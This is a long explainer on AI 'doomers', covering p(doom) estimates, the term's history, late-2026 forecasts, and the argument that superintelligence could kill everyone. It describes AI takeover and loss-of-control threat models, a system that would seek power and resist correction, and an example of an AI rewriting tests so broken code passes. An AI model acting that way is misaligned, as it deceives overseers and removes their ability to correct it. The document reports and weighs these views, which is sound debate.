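# AI "doomers" and the choice between accepting risk and accepting technological stagnation

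## The dispute in outline

In debates about artificial intelligence (AI), a "doomer" is roughly someone who thinks that advanced AI could well cause human extinction or a comparable disaster. Doomers hold that building machines smarter than people puts everyone's life at risk, so people may not survive to enjoy the benefits. Their opponents object that refusing to build such machines means giving up cures, wealth and knowledge that people may never reach unaided. On their view, holding back for good means accepting stagnation, a lasting halt or near-halt in technological progress.

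Many people who work on AI accept much of both claims, including Dario Amodei, the chief executive of the AI company Anthropic. In *We Must Pace the Frontier*, Amodei (2026) wrote that AI could cure most major diseases in the next five to ten years, and he mentioned that his father died of a disease that became curable a few years later. He also listed serious risks, including losing control of AI systems and the use of AI for bioterrorism. In his view, refusing to build the technology deprives humanity of its benefits, and building it too fast is reckless. He has a commercial interest in the question because his company sells AI, and he acknowledges that critics accuse him of hype, "doomerism" and seeking regulation that would suit his firm.

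Others reject the terms of the dispute. Franzen (2026), in *Why I'm not worried about AI killing us all*, worries less about AI killing humanity than about people using AI to oppress and kill others. Chanda Prescod-Weinstein, a physicist at the University of New Hampshire, denies that the kind of AI people fear is coming, in a post that appears in Common Dreams' *Urgent Calls to Halt AI Race Grow*. If she is right, much of the extinction risk disappears along with most of the extraordinary benefits, because the case for each depends on machines that far outperform people.

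### The basic terms

*Artificial general intelligence* (AGI) is AI that can do nearly all intellectual work at least as well as people. An AGI could keep a firm's accounts, plan its laboratory experiments, and learn an unfamiliar office job about as readily as a new employee. Narrow AI, such as a program that predicts the shapes of proteins, lacks this range and cannot also draft a contract.

*Superintelligence* is AI far more capable than the best humans in nearly every field. Chess programs have outplayed every human for years, but they are not superintelligent because they can only play chess. A superintelligence would outperform the best mathematicians, weapons designers and negotiators by a similar margin. Any estimate of that margin is a guess. In late November 2026, Common Dreams reported that Alexandr Wang, Meta's chief AI officer, had warned of a superintelligence "1,000 times smarter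 and more capable than humans in every field", but no scale exists for measuring such a difference. Many researchers worry about one route to superintelligence, recursive self-improvement, in which each generation of AI systems does the research that produces a better one, so the pace of human research no longer limits progress.

*Alignment* means making an AI system reliably pursue what its makers or users intend. Suppose a programmer asks a system to repair a program until it passes its tests, and the system rewrites the tests so that the broken program passes. The system has satisfied the literal request but not the programmer's intent. This is misalignment on a small scale, and the programmer can notice and undo it. Doomers fear the same kind of failure in cases where people can neither detect it nor switch the system off.

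An *existential catastrophe* is human extinction, or the permanent loss of most of what humanity could have achieved. A war that killed a billion people would not count if the survivors could rebuild. People disagree about whether it would count if everyone lived in comfort but AI systems made every important decision forever.

An *accelerationist* wants companies to develop AI as fast as possible, expecting the benefits to outweigh the dangers. A well-known example is the investor Marc Andreessen, who published a "Techno-Optimist Manifesto" in 2023. He also endorsed effective accelerationism, or "e/acc", a movement whose earliest known record is a newsletter published by four pseudonymous writers in May 2022. Its supporters generally consider the extinction risk from AGI negligible. They also argue that if the risk were larger, many competing AI systems in a free market would contain it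 better than a government could. But an accelerationist need not believe either claim. Someone could think the risk is substantial and still judge the benefits worth it, and evidence that the risk is real would not be enough to change that person's mind.

*p(doom)* is the probability a person assigns to AI leading to extinction or a similarly permanent catastrophe.

### How "p(doom)" spread, and why the figures differ

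The term "p(doom)" borrows its notation from probability theory, where P(A) is the probability of an event A. The programmer Tim Tyler was apparently the first to write it, in a comment of 25 May 2009 on LessWrong, a discussion site for people interested in reasoning and the future of AI. For more than a decade it was shorthand and something of a dark joke among that site's readers and some AI researchers. It reached a wider public in 2023. OpenAI released GPT-4 in March of that year, and Geoffrey Hinton and Yoshua Bengio, the two most-cited computer scientists, began to warn publicly about the technology they had helped to create.

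Both men signed the Statement on AI Risk, which the Center for AI Safety, a non-profit, published on 30 May 2023. In its single sentence, the signatories agree that reducing the risk of extinction from AI should be "a global priority" alongside pandemics and nuclear war. The first signatories included more than a hundred professors of AI and the heads of OpenAI, Google DeepMind and Anthropic. David Krueger, then at the University of Cambridge, had suggested keeping it to one sentence so that people who disagreed about much else could sign. Because it was so short, signing it committed no one to a probability, date or policy. The signatures are good evidence that serious researchers took the danger seriously, but very little evidence of how large it is.

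Critics objected immediately. Some suspected a publicity exercise or an attempt by large companies to shape the coming rules. The computer scientist Timnit Gebru pointed out that some of those raising the alarm had invested billions of dollars in the companies concerned. Sceptics at Human Rights Watch wanted scientists to work on the known harms of AI instead of speculative ones. Dan Hendrycks, who directs the Center for AI Safety, answered that societies can manage several risks at once.

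The statement gives no probabilities, but in a survey from the same year, the research group AI Impacts asked AI researchers how likely AI was to cause human extinction, or similarly severe and permanent disempowerment, within the next 100 years. The median answer was 5% and the mean was 14.4%, because a minority with high estimates pulled up the average. The respondents all answered the same question, so their estimates can at least be compared with one another, unlike most figures that well-known people give in interviews.

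Estimates of "doom" are hard to compare partly because they can refer to different outcomes. In April 2023 Paul Christiano, who pioneered training chatbots on human feedback while at OpenAI, put the chance that humanity would irreversibly spoil its future within ten years of building powerful AI at about 50%, and the chance of extinction at about 20%. Headlines gave the larger number as his estimate of "doom", so a reader who compared it with someone else's estimate of extinction would be comparing different events.

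Estimates of risk are also easy to confuse when they cover different time spans. La Nouvelle Tribune's *Le « parrain » de l'intelligence artificielle met en garde contre un risque* (2026) gives both Christiano's figure of 15%, from September 2026, and Hinton's of 10 to 20%, from December 2024. Christiano's is for a catastrophic loss of control within three years, while Hinton's is for extinction within thirty. If the yearly risk were constant, 15% over three years would mean about 5% a year and roughly 80% over thirty years, which is four to eight times Hinton's figure. This conversion is only for comparison and does not estimate either man's real opinion, because neither has claimed that the risk is constant, and people might survive a loss of control.

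Estimates also depend on the conditions attached to them. In November 2026 Christiano also spoke of something like a coin flip on an AI takeover, by which he means AI systems deciding what happens on Earth in place of humans. As La Nouvelle Tribune noted, he attached that figure to a world where the laboratories build as fast as they can and nobody intervenes. A more common hidden condition is that someone builds AGI at all. A person who thinks there is a 50% chance of AGI this century, and a 20% chance that it kills everyone if it arrives, can truthfully report either 20% or 10% (0.5 × 0.2, ignoring disasters from lesser AI). It can also matter whose judgement a number reflects. Hinton said in 2024 that his own impression was above 50%, and that he came down to 10 to 20% after allowing for the views of others.

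For these reasons some critics would drop the term altogether, and regard quoting a p(doom) mainly as a signal that the speaker has thought about the subject. That seems too harsh, because others can dispute a figure if the speaker specifies the outcome, period and conditions it covers. A figure given without those details conveys little more than how alarmed the speaker is.

### Where AI stands in late 2026

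AI systems now do a good deal of skilled work, mostly under human direction. In June 2026 Amodei claimed in *Policy on the AI Exponential* that in four years AI models had gone from barely writing a coherent line of code to writing most of the code at major AI companies. GPT-6.2 Astra, which OpenAI released on 17 November, scored 84.5% on the company's own test of drug-discovery chemistry, against 58.2% for the earlier GPT-5.6 Sol, according to FORSMILE's *今週のAIニュース9選* (2026). Three days later Levent Alpöge, a mathematician at Anthropic, released a proof of the Riemann hypothesis, a conjecture about prime numbers open since 1859, which he had produced with Anthropic's AI model, Claude. Computer checks confirmed the proof within a day, though no human yet fully understands it, as the mathematician James Maynard observed in International Business Times' *Claude-Assisted Proof of the Riemann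 Hypothesis* (2026). Even so, Amodei thinks today's AI cannot build its own successor without people, but expects that this may change soon, according to Freedom Bunker's *Skynet With A Press Office* (2026). Such results have made the dispute harder to treat as science fiction, but Franzen traces the latest wave of public alarm largely to a resignation. On 8 September the researcher Jacob Coxon left Anthropic and accused both it and OpenAI, his previous employer, of "gambling with our lives". Within ten days the subject was on general television news, in reports such as Brown's *How AI could trigger the apocalypse, according to some researchers* (2026), and by late November some members of the US Congress were demanding a ban on superintelligence.

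### Three questions

Settling the dispute first requires an estimate of how likely disaster is. Past frequencies can't provide one, because AI has never caused human extinction and no one would survive to record it if it had. Estimates therefore rest on a series of claims: that people will build superintelligence, that it will be misaligned, that they will fail to notice or correct this in time, and that the result will be fatal. Someone who doubts any of these claims should have a lower p(doom) than someone who accepts them all.

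The choice also depends on how bad the disaster would be compared with what people would forgo by holding back. If extinction is nine times as bad as successful AI is good, going ahead has a positive expected value only when the risk is below 10%. If it is ninety-nine times as bad, the limit falls to 1%. Two people who agree that the risk is 5% can therefore reach opposite verdicts. The comparison depends largely on whose interests they count. A patient with an incurable illness may lose everything through a ten-year delay, whereas people who would be born centuries from now lose little by the delay and everything by extinction.

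The arithmetic above treats AI as a single gamble with fixed odds, which we can only take or refuse. Amodei (2026), in *We Must Pace the Frontier, Part 2*, rejects that picture, which he compares to rolling "grim cosmic dice". He argues that the size of the risk depends on how developers train and test their systems and on whether they hold back a model when something looks wrong. If so, a slower or more careful route might keep most of the benefits with much less danger, and a delay of some years would be far from stagnation. But opponents of a slowdown often argue that if the United States holds back, China will build superintelligence first, so American restraint would give up the benefits of leading without removing the risk.

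Even people who want slower progress disagree about what is feasible. Amodei considers a pause in AI development infeasible and undesirable. In *Reacting to Dario’s “We Must Pace the Frontier, Part 2”*, Lifland (2026) replies for the AI Futures Project, a forecasting group, that making the risk very small would take many years of slowdown. The American lead over China is much shorter than that, so he thinks the slowdown would probably require an international agreement.

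## What people mean by "doomer"

Journalists and political opponents use "doomer" both for people who see a 5% chance that AI will kill everyone and for people who think that outcome is almost certain. These people can disagree about most of what governments should do. They also differ from the people who first used the word, most of whom believed that nobody could prevent the disaster they expected.

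### From peak oil to AI

By 2008 people were using "doomer" on internet forums about peak oil, the point at which world oil production starts to fall because supplies are running out. Members expected society to collapse soon afterwards. They had given up on preventing it, but some still hoped to live through it. Paul Chefurka, a Canadian who called himself a doomer, encouraged readers of his website to eat lower on the food chain, modify their homes and consider not having children. Chris Lisle, a US Army Ranger who wrote survival advice, urged his fellow doomers to "adopt a positive attitude".

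A more hopeless kind of doomer came from a cartoon posted on the message board 4chan in September 2018. Users there were drawing caricatures of various groups, with names modelled on "boomer", the nickname for people born in the two decades after the Second World War. The "Doomer" was a man in his twenties with a dark beanie and a cigarette who had "simply stopped trying". In 2019 an argument over a *New Yorker* essay brought the word to a wider public. In the essay, the novelist Jonathan Franzen denied that people could still avert a climate catastrophe. Some pessimists began calling themselves doomers, and many of them admired *Deep Adaptation*, a paper in which Jem Bendell, a professor of sustainability, argued that civilisation would soon break down whatever anyone did. The climate scientist Michael Mann called the paper "pseudo-scientific nonsense" and said that such despair led to the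 same inaction as denying climate change.

By 2023 "doomer" was a common word for pessimists about AI, but the usual complaint about doomers had changed. Mann accused climate doomers of discouraging action, whereas critics of AI doomers tend to accuse them of demanding far too much of it. AI doomers have not given up, since they want a moratorium, but Haldar warns in *AI doomers will doom us* that it would require a global police state able to look inside every data centre.

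Some AI doomers do talk as though the outcome were settled, but they keep campaigning. In May 2023 Geoffrey Hinton told a conference, "I'm not sure there is a solution" (Fortune, 2023). He had just retired from Google to speak more freely, and he then began a campaign to convince governments, companies and citizens of the danger, according to the Centre for Media, Technology and Democracy's *Geoffrey Hinton vs. The End of the World* (2025). In *The AI Doomers Are Getting Doomier*, Wong (2025) saw the whole group tilting towards "a sort of fatalism". His evidence included Nate Soares of the Machine Intelligence Research Institute (MIRI), who said it was too late to put sufficient technical safeguards in place. Yet that year Soares and Eliezer Yudkowsky, also of MIRI, published a bestselling book, *If Anyone Builds It, Everyone Dies*, and in September 2026 the hosts of ChinaTalk's *ModelTalk*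 marvelled at Soares's appearance on Tucker Carlson's show. By that November, opponents of the AI companies were protesting at Anthropic and suing to make the companies stop, according to Mowshowitz's weekly AI newsletter (*AI #195*).

### Plausible, probable or inevitable

*What is an "AI doomer"?* on AISafety.info, a site that explains AI risk to newcomers, distinguishes three beliefs that can get someone called a doomer.

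In the mildest sense, a doomer is someone who thinks extinction from AI is plausible enough to deserve attention and some sacrifice to prevent. Many AI researchers, engineers and policy analysts believe this, and so do the heads of several AI companies, who signed the one-sentence statement of May 2023. The journalist Garrison Lovely uses "doomer" in roughly this way. Obsolete's *The Doomers Feel Undeterred* describes a small but influential community who think that AI "could get so good it could be bad". The people he interviewed for it include Hinton, Yoshua Bengio and the computer scientist Stuart Russell.

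Yudkowsky and others at MIRI hold a stronger belief, that extinction is highly probable. They expect humanity to fail to prevent it, but they think trying is still worthwhile.

In its strongest sense, "doomer" means someone who believes extinction is inevitable and not worth trying to prevent. This sense comes closest to what the word meant in the climate debate. According to AISafety.info, the view is uncommon among people who worry about AI.

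Both sides can exploit the ambiguity. An opponent can ridicule the claim that extinction is inevitable, which few people believe, and act as though this also refuted the widely held view that extinction is plausible. A campaigner can cite the many eminent people who think extinction is plausible to support a policy that makes sense only if extinction is probable.

The label is also misleading about attitudes to technology in general. Outside AI, people use "doomer" for anyone pessimistic about technological progress, yet many AI doomers are enthusiastic about progress in other fields. A few people also apply the word to those who think AI will put artists out of work, or that AI will never achieve much.

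### A forecast, a value judgement, a policy and a temperament

"Doomer" conflates a forecast of what will happen, a judgement of how bad that would be, a view of what to do about it, and a temperament. Two people who agree on how likely extinction is may still disagree on nearly everything else.

The forecast and the policy are the easiest to confuse. In *AI 2027* (Kokotajlo, Alexander et al., 2025), former OpenAI researcher Daniel Kokotajlo and his co-authors described a scenario in which AI systems take over AI research within about two years. They said it was "not a recommendation or exhortation" and that they aimed to predict accurately. In November 2026 the same group published a new forecast and called for pausing or slowing frontier development. A reader could accept the forecast and reject the advice, for example because they expect China to ignore any pause.

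Some people make an equally dramatic forecast but favour the opposite policy. *The Three Main Doctrines on the Future of AI*, by Amadori, Behrens and colleagues, sorts experts by what they predict. One of its categories, the "dominance doctrine", holds that whoever first builds sufficiently advanced AI will be able to neutralise every opponent's defences cheaply. People who believe this have equally strong reasons to fear the technology and to want their own country to build it first.

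People disagree most about how bad an outcome would be when nobody dies in it. Suppose people build an aligned superintelligence and then leave all important decisions to it. In *AI #197*, the newsletter writer Zvi Mowshowitz opposes this "handoverism" even for aligned systems. Someone who would welcome the handover could make the same prediction as Mowshowitz and report a much lower p(doom), because they would not count that future as doom.

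Temperament varies just as widely. In his Thanksgiving newsletter, *AI #196*, Mowshowitz gave thanks that "we are not dead yet, nor do we yet seem doomed". Kaste's NPR report *As AI advances, doomers warn the superintelligence apocalypse is nigh* describes Jim Miller, an economist at Smith College whose forecast has led him to put off risky surgery for a potentially fatal brain condition. His reasoning may be gloomy, but it is not resignation. A risky operation trades some danger now for a better chance of living many more years, and that trade is worse for someone who doubts that anyone will get those years.

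Yudkowsky fits the popular image best. He thinks extinction is highly probable, though he is still trying to prevent it, and he wants nobody to build superintelligence. Hinton and Bengio also fear extinction, but Hinton's published estimate of 10 to 20% means he thinks humanity will probably survive, so he is a doomer only in the mildest sense.

Dario Amodei is harder to classify because he warns about losing control of AI but runs Anthropic, which builds some of the world's most capable systems. Some critics accuse him of doomerism, while some campaigners think he doesn't take the danger seriously. Holly Elmore directs PauseAI US, which wants an international treaty to pause frontier development. She told Shapira in *Let's CALL OUT the AI Doom "Enablers" Joining OpenAI & Anthropic*, speaking of a researcher who had joined Anthropic, "You don't get to be serious about safety and work at Anthropic."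 She objects to what such people do, and her objection doesn't depend on their p(doom) being too low.

Someone could put the risk of extinction from AI at 1%, lower than many people who build AI for a living, and still want a ban. A 1% chance of eight billion deaths is 80 million expected deaths, and they may think no company is entitled to impose that on others. They count as a doomer only if the word refers to the policy a person supports rather than the probability they give to extinction.

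Someone could equally put the risk at 50% and still go ahead. Miller described how a chief executive might reason that if superintelligence is going to kill everyone, a rival will build it soon anyway, so by building it first he has "maybe taken off a couple of weeks" from everyone's lives. He has a doomer's forecast but behaves like an accelerationist. He may not expect the benefits to outweigh the dangers, but he goes ahead because he thinks his own restraint would make almost no difference.

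AISafety.info describes separate vocabularies that Rob Bensinger has proposed for some of this. He calls people with a p(doom) below 2% "AGI risk fractionalists", those around 2 to 20% "AGI-wary", around 20 to 80% "AGI-alarmed" and above 80% "AGI-grim". He uses other terms, such as "AGI eventualists", for views on whether and when to build AGI. The bands are useful because the woman at 1% would no longer share a name with Yudkowsky, but using them still means assuming that everyone's p(doom) refers to the same event.

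### What people currently estimate

People usually quote these estimates without an outcome or a period, so the table below gives both with each number. David Dalrymple, who previously worked on formally verified safeguards for AI, discussed his estimate in The Cognitive Revolution's *Alignment with Awakening* (2026). Ryan Greenblatt, chief scientist at the safety group Redwood Research, gave his in the Dwarkesh Podcast's *Human level AIs might build runaway superintelligences by 2032* (2026). The estimate of Evan Hubinger, who heads alignment science at Anthropic, appeared in Business Today. Paul Christiano, who now sits on OpenAI's board, gave his in November 2026, and Mowshowitz (2026) quoted him in *On Dwarkesh Patel’s November 2026 Podcast With Paul Christiano*. Kokotajlo's figure is second-hand. In *The Approach of the 2030s*, the blogger Twyman calls him a doomer and reports that he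 sees a 30% chance of humanity surviving the arrival of superintelligence.

| Who | When | Estimate | Of what |
|---|---|---|---|
| David Dalrymple | July 2026 | 5%, down from a higher figure | "p(doom)", outcome and period unspecified |
| Evan Hubinger | September 2026 | above 10% | human extinction from misaligned AI within the decade |
| Geoffrey Hinton | December 2024 | 10–20% | human extinction within thirty years |
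| Paul Christiano | November 2026 | "more like a 10% risk than a 1% risk" | loss of control to AI over the next year |
| Ryan Greenblatt | August 2026 | roughly 35–40% | some form of AI takeover by 2040 |
| Daniel Kokotajlo | reported February 2026 | 70% | humanity not surviving the transition to superintelligence |

Christiano puts the risk over the next year at "significantly more" than 10% if developers move at full speed without precautions that would slow them significantly, a condition the table leaves out. He also sees about a one-in-three chance of superintelligence within a year on the current path. Multiplying that by his 50% chance of a takeover if nobody slows down gives about 17% (1/3 × 1/2), which is consistent with his answer. This is only a rough check, because a takeover could come some time after superintelligence does. Not all of his earlier published estimates were lower.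 According to Longterm Wiki, they included a 22% chance of an AI takeover at any time, and he called the numbers rough.

Dalrymple's estimate shows that someone can be optimistic about the outcome without being optimistic about politics. He thinks global coordination on safe AI is no longer plausible. His hopes depend on aligned AI systems recognising shared notions of good and forming defensive coalitions.

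These six people are not a representative sample. They are well known because they think about AI risk, and people who consider the risk negligible seldom publish a number. Surveys of AI researchers avoid some of this problem, but they are becoming dated. In January 2026, Qubit's Hungarian article *Nem fejlődik elég gyorsan az AI, halasztani kell a világvégét* ("AI isn't developing fast enough, the end of the world must be postponed") still cited a 2024 study in which researchers gave a 5% chance of AI turning against humanity. The figure matches the median from AI Impacts' 2023 survey, and the study is probably the published version of that survey. If so, the article's description is narrower than the survey's question, which also covered permanent disempowerment, and that could happen without AI turning against anyone. The respondents also answered before the systems of 2025 and 2026 existed,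 so their median is poor evidence of what researchers think now.

Even when people answer the same question, their estimates can split between extremes. *Various AI doom pathways and how likely they are*, a LessWrong post, cites a survey in which answers about extinction formed two clusters, one low and one high. The post infers that people are using fundamentally different methods, since small disagreements over details would produce a single cluster. But two clusters could also appear without any difference in method. A forecast of extinction depends on four claims in a row, from the building of superintelligence to a fatal result, and the estimates could split if people who doubt one claim tend to doubt the others. Someone who gives each claim 90% ends up at about 66%, while someone who gives each 50% ends up at about 6%.

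### The alarm of autumn 2026

Warnings about AI became much more urgent in November 2026, mainly because the people giving them now expected events sooner. Kokotajlo had previously moved his forecast later. *AI 2027* treated 2027 as the most likely year for AI to take over its own development, though the median forecasts behind it were somewhat later. At the turn of 2026, he wrote that things were going "somewhat slower" than the scenario and gave a date of around 2030, as reported in The Independent's *AI ‘could be last technology humanity ever builds’*. His group's updated model put superintelligence in 2034. Ten months later, *Q3.5 Timelines Update* (Lifland, Halstead and colleagues, 2026), which Kokotajlo co-wrote, moved the critical date back to 2027.

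They were forecasting the arrival of what they call a superhuman AI researcher, roughly the point at which a company would rather rely on AI alone than on the best human researchers in the world without AI. In August, Kokotajlo, the most bullish of the group, had given this a 50% chance before 2029. By 10 November, all of them thought it would likely arrive during 2027 if nobody deliberately slowed down.

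The main reason was a 5 November report from METR, a research group that measures AI capabilities. METR estimated that Anthropic was making progress about twice as fast as its historical rate, though anything from 1.3 to 3 times as fast would not have been surprising, and guessed that AI accounted for perhaps 80% of the acceleration. From this, Lifland and colleagues calculated that AI alone had sped up progress by a factor of 1.7. Less than three months earlier, even Kokotajlo's version of their model had put the probability of a speed-up that large by November below 4%.

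Mother Jones collected several remarks from the same few weeks. Kokotajlo wrote, "I am scared, sad, and angry." Christiano said there was a reasonable chance that, within six months, a disaster would kill very large numbers of people or the government would be overthrown. Ajeya Cotra of METR said that some evidence "naively implies that we would reach extreme superintelligence within a year". She added that if AI went through that feedback loop, she expected the resulting systems to be able to overpower human civilisation very easily in a conflict.

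The three alarmed experts are not fully independent sources of evidence. Cotra works for the group that produced the report, she and Christiano are married, and the report strongly influenced both Christiano and Kokotajlo. Christiano was also alarmed by how AI systems performed on research tasks in mathematics and computer science. But outsiders cannot check the report properly, because Anthropic redacted the most important data as proprietary. Later in November, OpenAI published research with richer data, which found only a small increase in the rate of progress by a similar measure. Mother Jones also found that even among people who fear AI takeover, most expected extreme risks in a few years, not a few months.

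Mowshowitz shares most of their worries but thought some people were going too far. In *Quickly, There's No Time* (2026) he put the chance of a superhuman AI researcher in 2027 at somewhat under 50%, and called losing control of the future that year realistic but unlikely. He suspected that much of the shift came from people catching up with evidence they should have taken into account months before. He thought plans should work whether or not superintelligence arrives in 2027. He also observed that the dangers Christiano described were close to those he might have described in 2016, apart from the timing.

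### Who accepts the label, and who uses it as an insult

Few people introduce themselves as doomers, though Liron Shapira comes close. He hosts a show called *Doom Debates*, asks his guests "What's Your P(Doom)?" and belongs to PauseAI US. Others accept the word when someone applies it to them, or use it because it is short. More often, journalists and opponents apply the label, as NPR did with Miller.

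Some opponents use "doomer" as an insult. Haldar writes of a "doomer cabal" that would decide which uses of computers are malicious. *AI Doomer Doublethink*, by internetofbugs, also has a hostile title, but it sets out the doomers' reasoning step by step before disputing it. One of its objections is that reporters describe AI systems as having tried to blackmail or murder someone when the tests were contrived and showed no such thing. Readers who took offence at the title would miss this objection, which deserves an answer.

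American officials and executives have often dismissed the worry without using the word "doomer". When an interviewer asked Mark Zuckerberg in 2016 whether fear of an AI takeover was valid or hysterical, he answered "more hysterical". Business Today reported that President Trump called such fears a "hoax" and a "sick conspiracy" in a September 2026 call with Nvidia's chief executive, Jensen Huang. However, one of the outlet's headlines applies "hoax" to the backlash against data centres, so it is not certain which he meant. Vice President Vance has said that the future of AI "is not going to be won by hand-wringing about safety". David Sacks, who co-chairs the president's council of science advisers, argued instead that if companies have dangerous unreleased models, they should slow down themselves rather than ask the government to intervene. His objection is about who should act, so a person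 with a high p(doom) could share it.

Some people dismiss doomers as odd. Many doomers come from the rationalist movement that Yudkowsky founded, or from effective altruism, which tries to apply careful reasoning to charity. The computer scientist Cal Newport argued in the *New York Times* that apocalyptic talk from leading figures in AI reflects how rationalists have always spoken about it, and does not mean that they have seen special evidence. Singal, who discloses that he donates to effective altruist causes, replies in *Will AI Kill You?* that people's lifestyles have no bearing on whether they are right, and that Huang, whom Newport offers as a calmer voice, has more reason than anyone to oppose a panic. This answers the mockery, but part of Newport's argument still holds. If a hundred experts learned to think about AI from the same few writers, their agreement is weaker evidence than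 that of a hundred people who reached the same view separately. That is a reason to examine their arguments more closely, but it is not evidence for the opposite view.

People who worry about AI disagree about whether to use the word "doomer". Some of them argued on LessWrong in 2023 that it turns a belief into an identity. Someone who says "given the evidence I have seen, I believe X" can change their mind next month, they said, but once others call that person a doomer, changing their mind means leaving a group, and people start to argue as rival tribes. The critics also found that acquaintances at a party defined the word in different ways. They recommended a specific description, such as "people who assign 80% or more to doom", or at least a neutral term such as "AI pessimist".

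One reply was that "AI pessimist" would also cover critics such as Timnit Gebru and Emily Bender, who think badly of the AI industry but scorn talk of extinction. Another was that the doomers had left their opponents with no other name for them. The doomers used to speak of the "AI safety community", but Yudkowsky campaigned to replace that name because he thought others had taken it over, and his substitute, "AI notkilleveryoneism", never caught on. Some people working in AI safety in Berkeley also used "doomer" among themselves, without contempt, for a set of beliefs that often go together. One participant blamed social media for the tribalism and said it would arise whatever words people chose.

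The critics were right that the word "doomer" does harm, but people still need a short word, as their opponents argued. AISafety.info concedes that no alternative has gained traction. "Doomer" is adequate for describing a movement if the speaker says which belief it refers to. Stating one person's probability of doom and preferred policy takes only a few more words than calling them a doomer, and is much harder to misunderstand.

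### Did the doomers speed up the race?

Gary Marcus, a cognitive scientist and long-standing critic of the AI industry, argued in early 2026 that doomers had sped up the technology they wanted to slow down. In *How AGI-is-nigh doomers own-goaled humanity*, he says that by announcing that AGI was near, they gave the companies free publicity, helped to make them rich, and helped to persuade the US government that the technology was vital to national survival. When Amodei refused to let the military use Anthropic's AI for mass surveillance or for autonomous drones without human supervision, the defence secretary, Pete Hegseth, turned to OpenAI instead. Marcus thinks the hype may partly explain why Hegseth pushed so hard. He adds that melodrama about the future drew attention away from cybercrime, misinformation and deepfake pornography.

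Marcus wants much more work on AI safety and says that even ten or twenty years would not be long, so he is not an accelerationist. He also quotes the writer Casey Mock, who says the doomers' predictions have been wrong "nearly without exception".

It has become harder to argue that doomers were wrong. In the summer of 2025, Marcus saw no evidence that AI could outcompete human scientists except in menial work, such as autocompleting code. By November 2026, Mother Jones was describing frontier models as superhuman at mathematics and parts of theoretical physics. Shapira's side has enjoyed the reversal. In July, Shapira (2026) spent almost half an hour of *Anthropic's AI Went on a Hacking RAMPAGE, Leopold's Fund CRASH* on predictions about AGI that Marcus had made in 2022.

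Mowshowitz answered this kind of criticism, though not Marcus by name, in *AI #194*. He called the record of those who worry about AI "shockingly accurate" and argued that a missed date should cost a forecaster only some credibility. In 2016 the statistician Nate Silver gave Donald Trump a real chance of becoming president when others thought Hillary Clinton was 99% certain to win. A Clinton victory would not have made Silver's forecast foolish. Similarly, an event should arrive later than a good forecaster's median date about half the time. The principle is sound, but it applies only to people who gave probabilities, not to someone who said flatly that AGI would arrive by a certain year and turned out to be wrong.

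Whether the doomers sped up the race is a separate question, and Marcus offers little evidence that isolates their influence. Investors and officials could hear much the same forecast from the companies. Kokotajlo and colleagues noted in 2025 that the heads of OpenAI, Google DeepMind and Anthropic had all predicted AGI within five years. Warnings also don't always help the companies commercially. Business Today reported that investors sold shares when Amodei called for a slower pace in September 2026 and his rivals agreed, at a time when both OpenAI and Anthropic were preparing to go public.

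Still, part of the accusation would hold even if the doomers were right. A government that believes AI will soon be able to overpower any army has a reason to restrain the technology and also a reason to get it first. An accurate warning can prompt either response, and the person who gives it can't choose which. Doomers can reply that if they had stayed silent, officials would have heard only the companies' promises about the technology.

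## Why doomers think advanced AI could kill everyone

Eliezer Yudkowsky and Nate Soares gave the best-known statement of the doomers' case in their 2025 book, *If Anyone Builds It, Everyone Dies*. They expect everyone on Earth to die if any company or country builds a superintelligence with methods like today's and without understanding AI much better than people do now. They don't think building it is inevitable, and they want an international treaty to prevent it.

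The argument has six premises. People can build superintelligence. It may come soon, before anyone has adequate safeguards. Current training methods do not reliably give a system the goals its makers intend. A capable system with the wrong goals has reason to gain power and resist correction. People would lose a contest with it. They may not get a second chance after the first serious failure. Someone who firmly rejects any one of these premises can stop worrying about this route to extinction, though not about others, such as terrorists using AI to make a weapon.

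Liron Shapira calls the argument the "Doom Train" because people get off at different stops. Shapira groups dozens of objections under eleven main stops, from "AGI isn't coming soon" to the hope that a hostile superintelligence would spare people out of curiosity.

### Intelligence far beyond the human level

Yudkowsky and Soares describe intelligence as two abilities, predicting what will happen and steering events towards a chosen outcome. They see no reason to think that human brains are near the limit of either. Nerve cells fire at most a few hundred times a second, while transistors switch billions of times. A company can also copy a trained AI onto thousands of computers, which nobody can do with a skilled engineer.

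The psychologist Steven Pinker thinks doomers misunderstand intelligence. On 20 September 2026 Scott Alexander, a psychiatrist and blogger who helped write *AI 2027*, challenged him to a public debate. In *An Open Letter to Scott Alexander*, Pinker (2026) declined because he considers such debates a spectator sport, but he stood by his view that most doom scenarios are "preposterous". He objected that doomers treat intelligence as a single quantity of power, which they extrapolate from animals to dull people, to clever people and finally to an all-knowing machine. He argues that any intelligent system is a mechanism that solves some problems well and others badly, and that it is limited by its knowledge of the world, which it can gain only through observation and experiment.

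Alexander replied that he doesn't need a theory of intelligence, only the fact that GPT-6 is more intelligent than GPT-3 and the expectation that later models will improve in the same way. Skills could improve separately, but so far they have mostly improved together. He cites research by Ruan, Maddison and Hashimoto in which a single factor explained about 80% of the variation in AI models' scores on tests ranging from grammar to software engineering. Psychologists find a similar common factor in people, and Pinker himself has defended it. Alexander also recalls a 2017 spoof paper which argued that machines can never be larger than people because size has many dimensions (a snake is long but not tall), even though a cruise ship is clearly larger than a person.

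Alexander is also right that Pinker has underestimated progress. In 2023 Pinker pointed to models that could not infer that someone alive in the morning and the evening was alive in the afternoon, and he doubted that models would improve exponentially. His underestimate is a reason not to expect AI to stall at its present level. But a factor that links the skills of existing models cannot show how far those skills will rise.

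Pinker's point about experiments holds up better. A cleverer scientist learns more from each trial but can't make five years of patient follow-up go faster. This would slow a superintelligence down more in medicine than in mathematics or hacking, where it can check most of its ideas on a computer. So the point is a better argument against very fast progress than against superintelligence itself. In *Ayn Rand Scores the Alexander-Pinker Brawl*, written in the novelist's voice, Robbins (2026) observes that Alexander and Pinker agree that AI is dangerous and that governments should regulate it but not ban it. They disagree about what kind of thing AI is.

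### Progress faster than safeguards

Yudkowsky and Soares decline to predict when superintelligence will arrive. Their argument requires only that it arrive before people know how to control it. The main reason to fear this is recursive self-improvement, a loop in which AI speeds up AI research.

That loop accelerates only if research speed grows faster than the amount of work each improvement takes. Suppose each generation of AI makes research 1.5 times as fast, while the next improvement takes 1.3 times as much work because researchers have already made the easy discoveries. Each generation then takes 1.3/1.5, or about 87%, as long as the one before. If the first took twelve months, the next would take about ten and the one after that nine, until the process reached some physical limit. If each improvement instead took 1.8 times as much work as the last, each generation would take 1.2 times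 as long, and progress would slow down even though AI was making researchers faster.

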